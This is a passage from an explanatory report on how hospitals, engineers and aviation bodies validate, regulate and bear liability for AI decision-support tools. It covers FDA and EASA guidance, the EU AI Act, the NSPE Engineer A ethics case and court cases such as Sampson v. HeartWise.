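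A wrong prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of a hospital that offers a heart-lung machine only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. Its model predicts 9% survival for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get the machine, and they die. When the developer retrains the model, the predicted survival for this group falls to 0%, even if better machines could by then have saved some of them.

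*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) shows mathematically that a model that predicts patients' risk can harm them and still be good at separating high-risk from low-risk patients once a hospital starts using it. The paper also considers calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk have the outcome. A model that is well calibrated both before and after a hospital adopts it has not changed what happens to patients, so it was useless for making decisions. The paper points out that falling accuracy can therefore be a sign that a tool is helping. It can also mean that the tool has got worse, and a hospital can't tell which from its ordinary records.

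### Keeping some cases outside the tool's choice

One remedy is a hold-out set, a randomly chosen group of patients for whom nobody sees the tool's output. In the example above, the hospital could hide the alerts for one patient in ten. The tool would have flagged ten of these 100 patients, and about five of the ten would develop low blood pressure. Among flagged patients whose doctors saw the alerts, only one in ten would. The hospital would learn that the tool still predicts well and that acting on its alerts helps. The developer could also safely retrain the tool on data from the hold-out patients. But about four of the ten flagged patients would develop low blood pressure that an alert could have prevented.

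Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating*, calculated how large a holdout group should be for a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. Doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, which lowers their risk. In a population with 400,000 pregnancies over five years, the best size was about 10,300 women, or 2.6%. A second method gave about 13,300. The calculation used synthetic data, so the small size of the group matters more than the exact figures. When in doubt, a larger group is safer, because too small a group produces a poor score for everyone else.

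It is harder to settle whether withholding the score from some patients is ethical. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, point out that a doctor should use every available tool for each patient, but if every doctor does so, the score eventually becomes inaccurate for all patients. A random sample without individual consent gives the best data. Asking for volunteers respects patients' choices, but volunteers tend to differ from other patients, so the updated score would fit the others less well. Holding out whole hospitals would treat patients in the same place equally but make care depend on where people live. Chislett and colleagues generally favour hold-out sets, but accept that if missing a score could seriously harm someone, even a volunteer's consent may not be enough. A tool distorts its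 own records most when it is very effective, which is also when withholding it does the most harm.

An alternative is a model that predicts what would happen to a patient with and without a given treatment. This approach requires good records of who received which treatment and why, and Balcarcel and colleagues warn that its assumptions may not hold.

Pipe inspections have a similar problem, but it is cheaper to fix. Suppose a model estimates that 30% of homes in district A and 10% in district B have lead pipes, when the true figures are 20% and 40%. The city can dig at 100 homes a year and sends every crew to A, where they find lead pipes at 20 homes. The model's estimate for A falls to 20%, still above B's 10%, so the crews go back to A the next year. They never dig in B, so the estimate for B, which was further off, stays at 10%.

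If the city had used 20 of its 100 digs on randomly chosen homes in B, crews would have found about eight lead pipes instead of the expected two, making the model's error obvious within a year. If the model had been right about B, the city would have found only about two fewer lead pipes that year. Flint's hydrovac inspections served a similar purpose. A check like this doesn't withhold help from anyone to get better data, although some families in A may wait longer.

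### Finding more disease

Records also depend on where a profession draws the line between disease and health. Detection tools find small, early abnormalities that doctors used to miss, and any that a pathologist diagnoses as cancer is recorded as cancer.

South Korea shows how much a tool can change what doctors record, though the tool was ultrasound, not AI. Clinics began offering cheap thyroid scans alongside a national screening programme, and by 2011 doctors were diagnosing thyroid cancer at 15 times the 1993 rate, as Hyeong Sik Ahn and colleagues reported in 2014. The death rate from the disease barely changed. Pathologists may have been right that nearly all these tumours were cancer, but a biopsy shows only what the cells look like at the time, not whether the tumour would ever have harmed the patient.

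Overdiagnosis also makes treatment look better than it is. If 20 of 100 patients die of a cancer within ten years, ten-year survival is 80%. If a new tool finds another 100 tumours that would never have harmed anyone, survival rises to 90%, or 180 of 200 patients, even though the same 20 patients die.

Professions sometimes narrow their definitions. In 2016, an international panel led by Yuri Nikiforov removed the word "carcinoma" from the name of one kind of thyroid tumour. The panel had studied 109 patients with these tumours, and after at least ten years of follow-up all were alive with no sign of the disease. A detector trained on older labels would still classify these tumours as cancer.

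The same concern applies to the extra cancers that radiologists found in the MASAI trial. If some of them would never have caused harm, developers who train the next program on those biopsies will teach it to find more cancers of that kind, and its measured sensitivity will be higher.

A single hospital can also change a category. When the managers in Lebovitz's study tested the chest X-ray tool, they changed the label for an enlarged heart from "abnormal" to "normal". This changed how many X-rays moved up the queue, although the patients' hearts were the same. Something similar could happen with bridges. If a drone finds hairline cracks that inspectors on the ground never saw, a deck's recorded condition may get worse in a year when the deck has barely changed. The agency would need to inspect some decks both ways to distinguish real deterioration from better detection.

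### What each kind of test can prove

A hospital or a utility that is considering a tool may see several kinds of evidence. They answer different questions.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test | How often the tool matches the labels in past records | Whether the labels were right, and whether using the tool changes anything |
| Regulator's clearance | That the tool met the legal requirements for its intended use | How often it will be wrong at this site, and often whether it helps |
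| Local validation | How often it is wrong on this site's own cases | Whether people make better decisions with it |
| Randomised trial | Whether results were better with the tool than without it, where the trial took place | Whether this holds elsewhere or for a later version |

Retrospective tests are the most common. *AI Models for Predicting Acute Kidney Injury (AKI) and Post-AKI Mortality* (2026) pools many of them and reports an average AUC of 0.834 for predicting kidney injury, but warns that hospitals should not treat this as guaranteed performance. Testing at several hospitals is better, but *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction* (2026), which reports such a test, says that only a prospective evaluation could show whether patient outcomes improve.

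Local validation is the best guide to how often a tool will be wrong at a particular hospital, provided the hospital checks enough cases. Suppose it checks 200 scans, 20 of which show the disease, and the tool detects 16 of those 20. The measured sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%, so the hospital can't tell from this result whether the tool is poor or excellent.

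A randomised trial gives the strongest evidence of whether a tool helps. It also avoids the feedback problem, because the tool has not influenced the comparison group's treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest randomly assigning whole units or hospitals to use a model or not. But trials are expensive and slow. The choice of outcome also matters, because if a trial measures the number of cancers found, an overdiagnosed cancer counts as a success.

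Hospitals often accept much less evidence than a trial would provide, as they did with Epic's sepsis model and do with most cleared devices. Airlines depend mainly on a regulator's certification, which for collision avoidance is based on simulated encounters and flight tests, because collisions are too rare for a randomised trial to be practical. Water utilities generally have no equivalent clearance, so their most useful evidence comes from testing a tool on their own records of breaks and then digging to check its predictions. This is closer to local validation than to a trial, but an exposed pipe is a much more reliable check on a prediction than a radiologist's opinion.

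In June 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of American doctors, adopted a policy on evidence for clinical decision-support tools. The AMA will work with medical societies, regulators and developers on standards for evidence attribution, evaluation and validation. *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (Henry, 2026) says that doctors should be able to see, depending on the tool, the data sources behind a recommendation and the strength of the evidence. A report to the same meeting said that the long-term effect of AI on patients was still undetermined.

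The policy doesn't yet specify how much evidence is enough. Evidence attribution suits a tool like OpenEvidence, which already cites studies. A sepsis score has no study to cite for an individual patient, so the useful information is how the score performed in validation. The AMA was more specific about the tools insurers use to review claims. It wants them audited at least once a year and after any material change. The same rule would be useful for doctors' tools.

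### Were the records ever neutral?

Defenders of these tools can point out that professional records were unreliable long before anyone trained software on them. Lebovitz and colleagues cite research in which radiologists missed up to 12% of breast cancers on the first mammogram. Bridge inspectors disagreed about the same bridges, and Flint's pipe records were often wrong. American health systems were spending less on Black patients before any program predicted their costs.

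Testing a tool can reveal this. One manager in Lebovitz's study, after seeing the bone-age results, said of her own profession, "I have no idea how good we [experts] are." A program's mistakes can also be easier to correct than people's. Changing one label removed most of the bias that Obermeyer and colleagues measured, and no one has found an equally quick way to change the habits of thousands of doctors.

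This is a good argument against treating the old records as a neutral standard, but a weaker defence of the tools. Doctors make different mistakes from one another, and a colleague may catch some of them, while a program repeats the same mistake for every patient. The doctors who reviewed the cost program's choices corrected very little.

A tool also doesn't expose inconsistency unless someone looks for it. The managers questioned their own labels because the tools had done badly, and they would have had little reason to if the tools had agreed with them. Obermeyer's team had unusual access to a commercial program's inputs, labels and results. Before buying a tool, a hospital could check for inconsistency by having two experts separately label the same sample of cases. If the experts agree on only 85% of the cases, a tool that agrees with one expert 95% of the time may just be copying that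 person's habits.

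## What do regulators and professional bodies require of the tool and of the person who signs?

Hospitals and utilities mostly choose how much evidence to collect about a tool, unless a law or professional rule sets the requirement. Some rules determine whether a tool's maker needs a regulator's approval before selling it, and others determine what a professional must do before signing.

American device law and European aviation guidance both require less of a tool if a professional can check its result before acting on it. Civil engineering has few rules about tools, so the engineer who seals the work bears most of the responsibility.

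### Which clinical software needs approval

In 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act took some decision-support software out of the American legal definition of a medical device. To qualify, software has to meet all four of the criteria that FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a signal or pattern from equipment such as a heart monitor.
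2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or treatment guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives her recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. Its purpose includes letting her independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

The criteria are law, and the rest of the guidance is FDA's interpretation of them. That interpretation does not bind companies or courts, but makers can use it to judge when the agency is likely to act.

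The first criterion keeps most machine-learned tools under FDA regulation, including Transpara, GI Genius and the retina program, because they analyse images. Small differences can decide whether a tool is regulated. One blood glucose result counts as medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor counts as a pattern. A program can be exempt if it summarises a radiologist's written findings, but not if it analyses the scan itself.

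FDA recommends that the maker meet the fourth criterion by stating who should use the software, for which patients, and what inputs it needs. The maker should also describe in plain language how the algorithm works, what data was used to develop it, and how it performed in validation. For each patient, the output should flag any missing or unusual inputs.

In one of FDA's examples, a program suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using the patient's record and the radiologist's report. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and the label summarises its performance. FDA still counts it as a device because the clinician can't tell which items in the record the program considered, whether the developers kept the training and validation data separate, what kinds of patient the data included, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

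FDA does not expect the clinician to follow every calculation. A summary of the general approach is enough, and the agency lists "AI/ML techniques" among the approaches a maker might name. An opaque model could therefore qualify if its maker disclosed the main variables behind each recommendation. But Rudin argued that such an explanation can misdescribe the model, and the heatmaps in Jabbour's experiment did little to help clinicians resist a biased one. The criterion also concerns what the software is intended to do. FDA mentions that some developers may need to test usability, but it does not ask them to show that clinicians catch wrong recommendations. Showing that would be far better evidence that clinicians can review the software's recommendations.

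### Urgent decisions

FDA does not accept that a clinician can review the basis of a recommendation when the decision is urgent. One of its examples of a device is software that analyses a patient's information to detect a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and raises an alert. FDA names no products, but the Epic sepsis model fits this description.

The agency's reason is automation bias, which it expects to get worse under time pressure. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), by Cooley, a law firm that advises device makers, objects that doctors make urgent decisions all the time and that FDA's only source is a 2004 aerospace paper. That paper is weak support, but newer experiments by Dratsch, Taib and others show that experienced readers do follow wrong output. Those experiments didn't vary time pressure, so they don't support FDA's claim that it makes the bias worse.

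Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that FDA also leaves open how soon a decision must be made to count as urgent. In one FDA example, predicting a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours is too urgent. In another, software that uses daily readings to predict whether a heart failure patient will need hospital care also supports a time-critical decision, although the admission might be weeks away.

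### One recommendation instead of a list

Under FDA's 2022 guidance, software that gave a single answer counted as a device even if only one treatment made sense, so a developer might have had to list alternatives that no doctor should choose to avoid the device rules. Under the 2026 guidance, FDA does not intend to enforce those rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

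Cooley describes this as allowing single-recommendation software to count as a non-device. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, read the text more closely and conclude that such software still fails the third criterion, so it is a device that FDA is choosing not to regulate. A developer can sell it under either reading, but under the second, FDA can start regulating it without any change in the law.

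FDA pairs each program it treats leniently with a similar one that it would regulate. The last column gives the additional criterion that the second program fails, according to *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, slides by two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026).

| FDA would not enforce the rules | FDA would, if the software | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts heart and circulation problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | predicted them for the next 24 hours | 4 |
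| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms, hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | also analysed spectroscopy data | 1 |
| Drafts a summary and diagnosis from a radiologist's findings | analysed the image itself | 1 |
| Assigns patients with chronic back pain to a type of care | did this for acute pain after an injury | 4 |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and a year after a lung transplant | predicted death during surgery from near real-time readings | 4 |

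Covington notes that FDA doesn't explain how a developer should decide that only one option is appropriate. The developer makes that decision in advance for thousands of patients. A doctor who sees only one antibiotic on the screen has less reason to think of another, and a patient's unrecorded allergy could make the recommended one dangerous.

FDA published this guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it on 29 January with a version that keeps the main policies. The passages on single recommendations, automation and plain-language descriptions that Gonzalez and Newberger quoted from the first version are nearly identical in the second.

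FDA doesn't examine how often software is wrong if the software falls outside device law. Gonzalez and Newberger think the agency has sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software, but they also worry about risk scores and likely diagnoses that nobody has properly validated. The Epic model shows why, since it was already running in hundreds of hospitals when the Michigan team found that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases. Letting clinicians see the score's inputs would not have revealed this, because a single doctor can judge whether a recommendation makes sense for her patient but can't learn the error rate from a description.

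General-purpose AI fits these criteria badly. A chatbot that links to its sources helps with the fourth criterion by giving a doctor something to review, but it may also be used for urgent questions. FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices on 18 August 2026, with comments due by 19 October. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the paper suggests judging risk by a device's autonomy and the clinical significance of what it does. It also suggests a "competency assessment" modelled on physician training, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. The paper is not draft guidance, so developers have no new rules to follow yet.

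### How European aviation tests a learned model

EASA wants the evidence for an AI system to match the risk and how heavily people rely on the system. For AI tools that aviation organisations use in their own work, it suggests that a tool may need no qualification of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in a safety-related activity without that check, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk. For example, a maintenance firm might use software to look for cracks in X-rays of aircraft parts. If an inspector also reads every X-ray in full, the inspector can catch cracks the software misses. If the inspector looks only at the images the software marks, nobody checks the rest, so the firm needs strong evidence about what the software misses.

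Learned models also need a different kind of test, because no one can write a requirement for each parameter of a network that recognises runways. EASA's answer is *learning assurance*, which its 2024 concept paper developed further. It consists of planned checks on the data and the training as well as on the finished software. For a runway-recognition network, the work would go roughly like this:

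1. The developer defines the conditions in which the model has to work, such as the distances, the light, the weather and the kinds of runway.
2. The developer collects and labels images, checks that they cover those conditions, and sets some aside for testing.
3. The developer trains the model, measures its errors on the images it has not seen, and checks that small changes to an image don't cause large changes in the result.
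4. Engineers convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer, which may mean rounding its numbers, and check that it still performs as well.
5. A separate review covers the data and the training.

Aviation regulators accept a failure that would destroy an airliner no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Flight tests alone could never show that a system meets this limit. If a system runs for n hours without a failure, statisticians can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3 ÷ n per hour, so showing a rate below one in a billion would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight.

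Regulators have dealt with the same problem in conventional software by examining how developers wrote and tested the code. Decades of airline service suggest that this works. Learned models have no comparable record, so for now a designer also has to limit the harm a model could do, for example by comparing its estimate of the aircraft's position with one from satellite navigation.

None of this is binding yet. EASA's concept papers are guidance that shows developers what the agency is likely to expect. In November 2025 it published its first proposal for formal specifications, NPA 2025-07. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers Level 1 (AI that assists people) and Level 2 (AI that cooperates with people), for systems that learn by supervised or unsupervised methods. It leaves reinforcement learning, knowledge-based and hybrid systems,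 and generative AI for later.

EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, which would write these general specifications into the rules for each part of aviation. It seems not to have appeared by early September, because EASA's paper for a conference that month lists the first proposal but not the second among its recent work. In June EASA (2026) published a draft of its next concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, which run with little or no human intervention.

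### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems. Most diagnostic software that uses machine learning falls in this group, because it is a medical device that an independent body must assess before sale. Software that follows only handwritten rules generally falls outside the Act's definition of AI.

Article 14, on human oversight, mainly concerns the maker, which must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, ignore or reverse a result, and stop the system. The maker must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias. Awareness alone will probably not be enough, since training about the bias did not reduce missed events in the 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and colleagues.

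Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations or people who use a system in their work. A hospital that deploys a high-risk tool will have to:

- follow the maker's instructions for use
- give the job of oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it
- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative enough for the tool's purpose
- monitor the tool, and stop using it and tell the maker if it appears to be dangerous
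- keep the tool's automatic logs for at least six months

These duties fall on the hospital, not on the radiologist it employs. If she has three minutes per patient and no authority to overrule the software, the hospital is breaking the rule.

The Act also lists AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in managing road traffic or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Software that monitors water pressure to prevent accidents would probably count. A model that ranks mains for replacement probably would not, because it guides spending over years and does not directly protect the network. A utility might want legal advice before relying on that reading.

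Most of the EU AI Act's duties don't apply directly to aircraft. The EU must instead take the Act's technical requirements into account when it makes aviation rules, and EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response. Those requirements include human oversight but not the deployers' duties in Article 26, so airlines' duties will come from aviation law.

The high-risk rules have not yet taken effect. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as water supply, and a year later for products such as medical devices. An amending law in force since July 2026 postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, the National Law Review reported that month. Until then, a European hospital's main legal duties for a diagnostic tool come from medical device law, data protection law and national health rules.

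### Few approvals in civil engineering

No American agency approves structural analysis programs, crack detectors or pipe rankings for general use. A city's building department reviews an engineer's plans, not the software behind them. The American bridge inspection rules set qualifications for the inspector who leads a team and require the leader to be at the bridge during routine inspections, so a drone with crack-detection software can help the team but can't replace the leader.

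Some uses are exceptions. The Federal Emergency Management Agency keeps a list of flood models that it accepts for the studies behind its flood insurance maps. Most are physical or statistical models, and the agency does not rely on the user's word that any of them works. Federal drinking-water rules require utilities to list what their service lines are made of. The rules let states decide which methods of identification are acceptable, so a state can accept or reject a predictive model like Flint's.

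The 2003 blackout led to a mandatory North American standard that, since 2018, has required transmission operators to have a separate monitor to notify control-room staff if their alarm software fails. FirstEnergy's operators had no such monitor in 2003. The standard doesn't approve any product, and it works equally well for hand-written and machine-learned alarm programs.

Some countries require a second check of the design. For the most complex structures on Britain's main roads, a separate firm must check the design with its own analysis. A second firm with its own model would have had a good chance of noticing the underestimated stress in Sleipner A's walls, while a reviewer who only read the original calculations could easily have missed it. These checks are expensive, so they make sense only where a failure would be very serious.

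### Three professional duties

The law gives pilots, engineers and physicians different kinds of responsibility.

| | Pilot in command | Licensed engineer | Physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Final authority over the flight | Responsible charge of the work | Independent judgement about the patient |
| When it applies | Before and throughout the flight | From the first design decisions to the seal | At each diagnosis and treatment decision |
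| Who tests the tools first | The aviation regulator | Often only the maker or the user | The regulator, if the software is a device |

American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for, and the final authority on, the aircraft's operation. International rules are similar. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot in command may break the flight rules as far as necessary, and the FAA may ask for a written report afterwards. A pilot following a resolution advisory may also leave an assigned altitude without the controller's permission. The pilot in command's authority lasts the whole flight, whoever is at the controls, and most of it concerns decisions made when no alarm is sounding, such as whether the aircraft is fit to fly.

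The World Medical Association's international code of ethics, revised in 2022, requires doctors always to exercise independent professional judgement. In 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the American bodies that license doctors, advised that a doctor who follows an AI tool's suggestion should be ready to explain why. Neither document requires doctors to understand the software.

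State law in the US generally defines an engineer's responsible charge as direct control and personal supervision of the work. North Carolina's licensing rules, for example, have long extended this control to research, planning, design, field supervision and review of the finished product. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) defines responsible charge as active engagement "from conception to completion". It adds that an engineer who only reviews drawings after someone else has prepared them, without helping to develop the design, is not in responsible charge. This rules out the practice, common in other kinds of work, of a senior person reading a finished document and signing it.

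In a policy adopted in 2024, the American Society of Civil Engineers says that AI cannot be accountable and cannot replace a licensed engineer's training, experience and judgement. The policy leaves responsibility with the engineer but gives little guidance on how much checking is enough.

### The engineer who sealed the software's work

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review considered that question in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. The case involves a general text program and an AI drafting tool, not a narrow decision-support tool.

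"Engineer A" is an experienced, licensed environmental engineer. A client hired the engineer to write a report on a chemical found in groundwater at a site the engineer had monitored for over a year, and to design changes to the groundwater infrastructure there. Engineer A was not a strong writer and had always had a mentor check drafts, but the mentor had retired. The engineer therefore put the client's information into AI software, which drafted the report, and used an unfamiliar AI tool to produce preliminary plans.

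Engineer A checked the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles and searching for copied phrases, then sealed it and sent it as a draft. Engineer A reviewed the plans only briefly and made a few adjustments for the site. The client thought the report read as if two people had written it but was otherwise satisfied. The plans had misaligned dimensions and left out safety features that local regulations required.

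The board made three rulings:

1. **The report.** Using AI to write it was partly ethical and partly unethical. Engineer A was competent and checked the text properly, but did not get the client's permission before putting private information into the software, and did not cite the technical sources.
2. **The plans.** Using a drafting tool was not wrong in itself. Sealing its output without keeping responsible charge over it was unethical.
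3. **Disclosure.** Engineer A had no duty to tell the client about the AI unless the contract required it, though the board favours openness when AI does much of the work.

The board's reasoning does not entirely support its third ruling. In its discussion, the board compares AI to a human contributor who deserves credit and concludes that Engineer A's use of AI warranted disclosure under the society's code, but it then rules that there was no obligation to disclose. Engineers would be sensible to disclose their use of AI, since the same reasoning could support a stricter ruling next time.

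Whether the board's ruling on privacy was right also depends on where the program ran. The board treated putting data into an "open-source" interface as much the same as making the data public. The board's worry was reasonable if the program was an online service, whether or not the model was open source, but if Engineer A had run an open-source model on an office computer, the data need never have left the building.

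The board's acceptance of the report is the hardest part to explain, because a review after the fact does not amount to responsible charge under NSPE's definition, and Engineer A's main contribution to much of the text was a careful review. The board compared this to checking an intern's draft. Engineer A had also gathered the information, prompted the software several times and studied the site for more than a year. A better final review would not have been enough for the plans, because the board expected an engineer to set guidelines and constraints before the software starts work, then question its output and understand the result.

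The comparison with an intern is useful but probably too generous to the software. A supervisor can ask an intern why a valve is missing and learn from the answer, and after a few months she knows what kinds of mistakes that intern makes. Engineer A had never used the drafting tool before. The board required at least as much scrutiny of AI work as of a person's, and an engineer should probably apply more when the tool is unfamiliar.

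### When the tool is opaque

A pilot has final authority over a flight, but she can meet that duty without knowing how ACAS X chose a climb, provided she knows when to follow it and when an exception applies. Someone else has examined the logic. A machine-learned landing aid would be a harder case because she could check its guidance against the runway on a clear day but not in fog, when the aid would be most useful. A regulator would have to be much more confident in the aid before approving it for fog.

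An engineer can rely on some results she didn't produce, such as a laboratory's figure for the strength of the steel in a beam, and still be in responsible charge of the design. A model's ranking of pipes is a similar input if she decides what it should predict, tests it on recent breaks, adds the cost of each possible failure and can move pipes up or down the list. If a vendor sends a finished list and she seals a replacement plan that follows it exactly, the vendor has made the main engineering decision. The model may be equally opaque in both cases, but she controlled more of the decision in the first.

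How a physician exercises independent judgement depends on what she can examine besides the tool's output. A radiologist can look at the mammogram and form her own view of a marked spot. A physician given a prediction of survival a year after a transplant can check the inputs, but she can compare the number only with her own rough estimate. She therefore has to judge whether the score is reliable for a patient like this one. The Federation of State Medical Boards advises physicians to explain their decisions, and she could do so by pointing to how the score performed in validation. If she could say only that the software recommended the decision, she would have given up the judgement that her duty requires.

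### When time is short

In aviation, certification and training determine most of the decision before the emergency. The pilot keeps some authority in the few seconds after an advisory, but she can mostly judge only whether following it would itself be dangerous.

Hospitals can make urgent alerts safer by asking for a small first step. A nurse who gets a sepsis alert can go to the patient at once without deciding whether it is right, and a doctor can then judge from the examination and tests. This doesn't work when the tool recommends an irreversible treatment, such as a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke, which can cause a fatal bleed if the diagnosis is wrong. The FDA treats software that recommends such drugs as a medical device.

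Engineers rarely have to respond within seconds, and an engineer who hasn't had time to check a design can refuse to seal it. After a flood or an earthquake, she can close a bridge before investigating. Pressure to rush usually comes from a deadline or a fee, as it may have for Engineer A, and neither excuses a cursory review.

A radiologist in a screening programme can be short of time even when each woman can safely wait a day for her result, because there may be a hundred more examinations to read. In its examples of software that meets the fourth criterion, FDA assumes that users will have enough time and training to study the basis of a recommendation. But the guidance is about the software, and it doesn't require hospitals to provide that time. A hospital could therefore use software that allows an independent review in principle but give its doctors no time to do one.

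The AI Act's requirement that overseers have the necessary support comes closer to dealing with workload, and EASA suggests asking developers whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. Airport security systems test screeners by projecting false images of weapons into scans of real luggage. A radiology department could test whether its readers' role is realistic by inserting a few old cases in which the software is known to have missed a cancer, and counting how many the readers find at their usual speed.

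## Who is legally liable when a conclusion reached with a tool is wrong?

A licensing board can discipline a radiologist and a regulator can act against a software company, but a patient who wants compensation usually has to sue. She can sue the radiologist for negligence, the hospital that employed the radiologist and bought the tool, or the tool's maker under product liability law. Passengers' families and people flooded by a burst main have similar choices. Courts have decided such cases about rule-based tools, but apparently not yet about a wrong result from a machine-learned tool in medicine, aviation or engineering.

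### The professional, the employer and the maker

A negligence claim against a professional depends on the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably competent professional would have done in the circumstances. Suppose software gives a mammogram a low risk score, the radiologist agrees, and the patient turns out to have cancer. The radiologist has not been negligent if most competent radiologists would also have missed the tumour. But if most would have seen it, the score is a weak defence, because the radiologist still had to read the image. American courts have reasoned similarly about simpler aids, allowing claims against practitioners who relied on an intake form that did not ask for a full medical history.

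The patient or their family also has to prove that the mistake caused the harm, usually on the balance of probabilities, which means a chance of more than 50%. Suppose staff wrongly ignore a sepsis alert, treat the patient three hours late, and the patient dies. Of 100 such patients, 60 would survive with prompt treatment and 45 with late treatment. Of the 55 who die after late treatment, 15 would have lived with prompt treatment, so the chance that the delay caused a given death is 15 ÷ 55, or about 27%. The family would lose under the 50% test, although some American states allow a claim for the lost chance of survival.

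Failing to use a tool can also lead to liability. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather forecasts. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but the court thought the whole trade could be at fault. A hospital might one day lose a similar case for not using software that clearly saves lives, though few tools are close to meeting that standard. An endoscopist who works without polyp-detection software, for example, could defend that choice by citing the *BMJ* panel that recommended against using it routinely.

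A hospital generally answers for its employees' negligence and can also be negligent itself, for example by copying another hospital's alert threshold without testing it. In *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta*, plaintiffs alleged that the hospital had harmed patients by not updating the software on a surgical microscope. The software handled administrative functions, so they could sue for ordinary negligence instead of malpractice, according to Stanford HAI's *Liability Risk Healthcare AI* (2024). An airline has a stricter duty under the international conventions on air travel, which require it to compensate passengers' families up to a limit even if nobody proves it was at fault.

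A tool's maker can be liable for a manufacturing defect, where a unit departs from its design; a design defect, which often means that a safer workable design existed; or inadequate instructions or warnings. American courts disagree about whether software counts as a product. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, the plaintiff blamed hospital order-entry software, particularly its handling of start times, according to Crowell & Moring's *Unhappy Consumers Will Drive the Next Wave of AI Lawsuits*. The court found a viable claim that a defective interface had led physicians to believe they had scheduled medication, according to the American Council on Science and Health.

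*Lowe* is one of 51 cases of injury involving software that two Stanford researchers reviewed. Most concerned software that was defective or had malfunctioned. In Kusterbeck's report on the review for Relias Media, one of the researchers, Neel Guha, said it remains uncertain how courts will divide liability when AI contributes to an injury.

Makers of some medical devices have a further defence, because federal law can override state-law claims that would impose different safety requirements. The US Supreme Court upheld this defence in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), as National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence* explains. But that case concerned a device with full premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding route. Nearly all AI devices have come through the 510(k) process, which generally leaves state claims open. Makers of software outside device law don't have this defence either.

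### When the maker has warned the expert

American courts also protect makers of prescription drugs and many medical devices through the *learned-intermediary doctrine*. A maker normally has to warn the people its product might harm, but when a doctor chooses the product for a patient, the maker can meet this duty by giving the doctor an adequate warning. The doctor knows the patient's history and can weigh the risks described in a technical leaflet that the patient would have trouble understanding.

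The learned intermediary doctrine covers only claims about warnings, so it doesn't protect the maker of a badly designed product. It also doesn't protect a maker whose warning was inadequate. If a maker told hospitals that its sepsis model caught most cases, but the model missed two thirds of them, the doctors would have lacked the information the doctrine depends on.

A maker's duty to warn is harder to apply to opaque AI tools than to drugs. A drug leaflet can warn against giving the drug to patients with kidney failure, and a doctor can act on that. The maker of a learned model may not know which patients it fails on, and might warn only that results can be wrong and that clinicians should use their own judgement. Such a warning gives a radiologist no reason to look harder at one scan than another. Makers generally have to warn of risks they knew about or should have discovered, so a court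 could reasonably ask whether the maker had tested the model on patients like the plaintiff.

The doctrine also requires an expert between the product and the person harmed, and someone who consults a chatbot alone has no such expert. *Winters v. OpenAI*, which a San Francisco court has grouped with other lawsuits over ChatGPT, is partly a product liability claim against the developer of a general-purpose AI. The plaintiff also wants to hold individual executives liable, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care*.

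### Sampson v. HeartWise

Joshua Sampson was 29 when he went to a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, in August 2015. His father had died eight months earlier, at 56, of a congenital heart defect, and the family wanted to know whether they had inherited it. The clinic, Isaac Health, belonged to two family doctors, William Nixon and Jeffrey Saylor. It used a screening programme under licence from HeartWise, a company in Austin, Texas. FindLaw's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* reproduces the Alabama Supreme Court's 2023 opinion, which describes how the programme worked:

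1. Clinic staff performed up to 31 tests, including an electrocardiogram (EKG), which records the heart's electrical activity, and an ultrasound of the heart's main pumping chamber.
2. They sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose staff typed them into its software.
3. The software compared each measurement with fixed protocols, developed by a doctor at the University of Minnesota, and produced a report marking it "normal" or "abnormal".
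4. HeartWise returned the report to the clinic without having a doctor review it.

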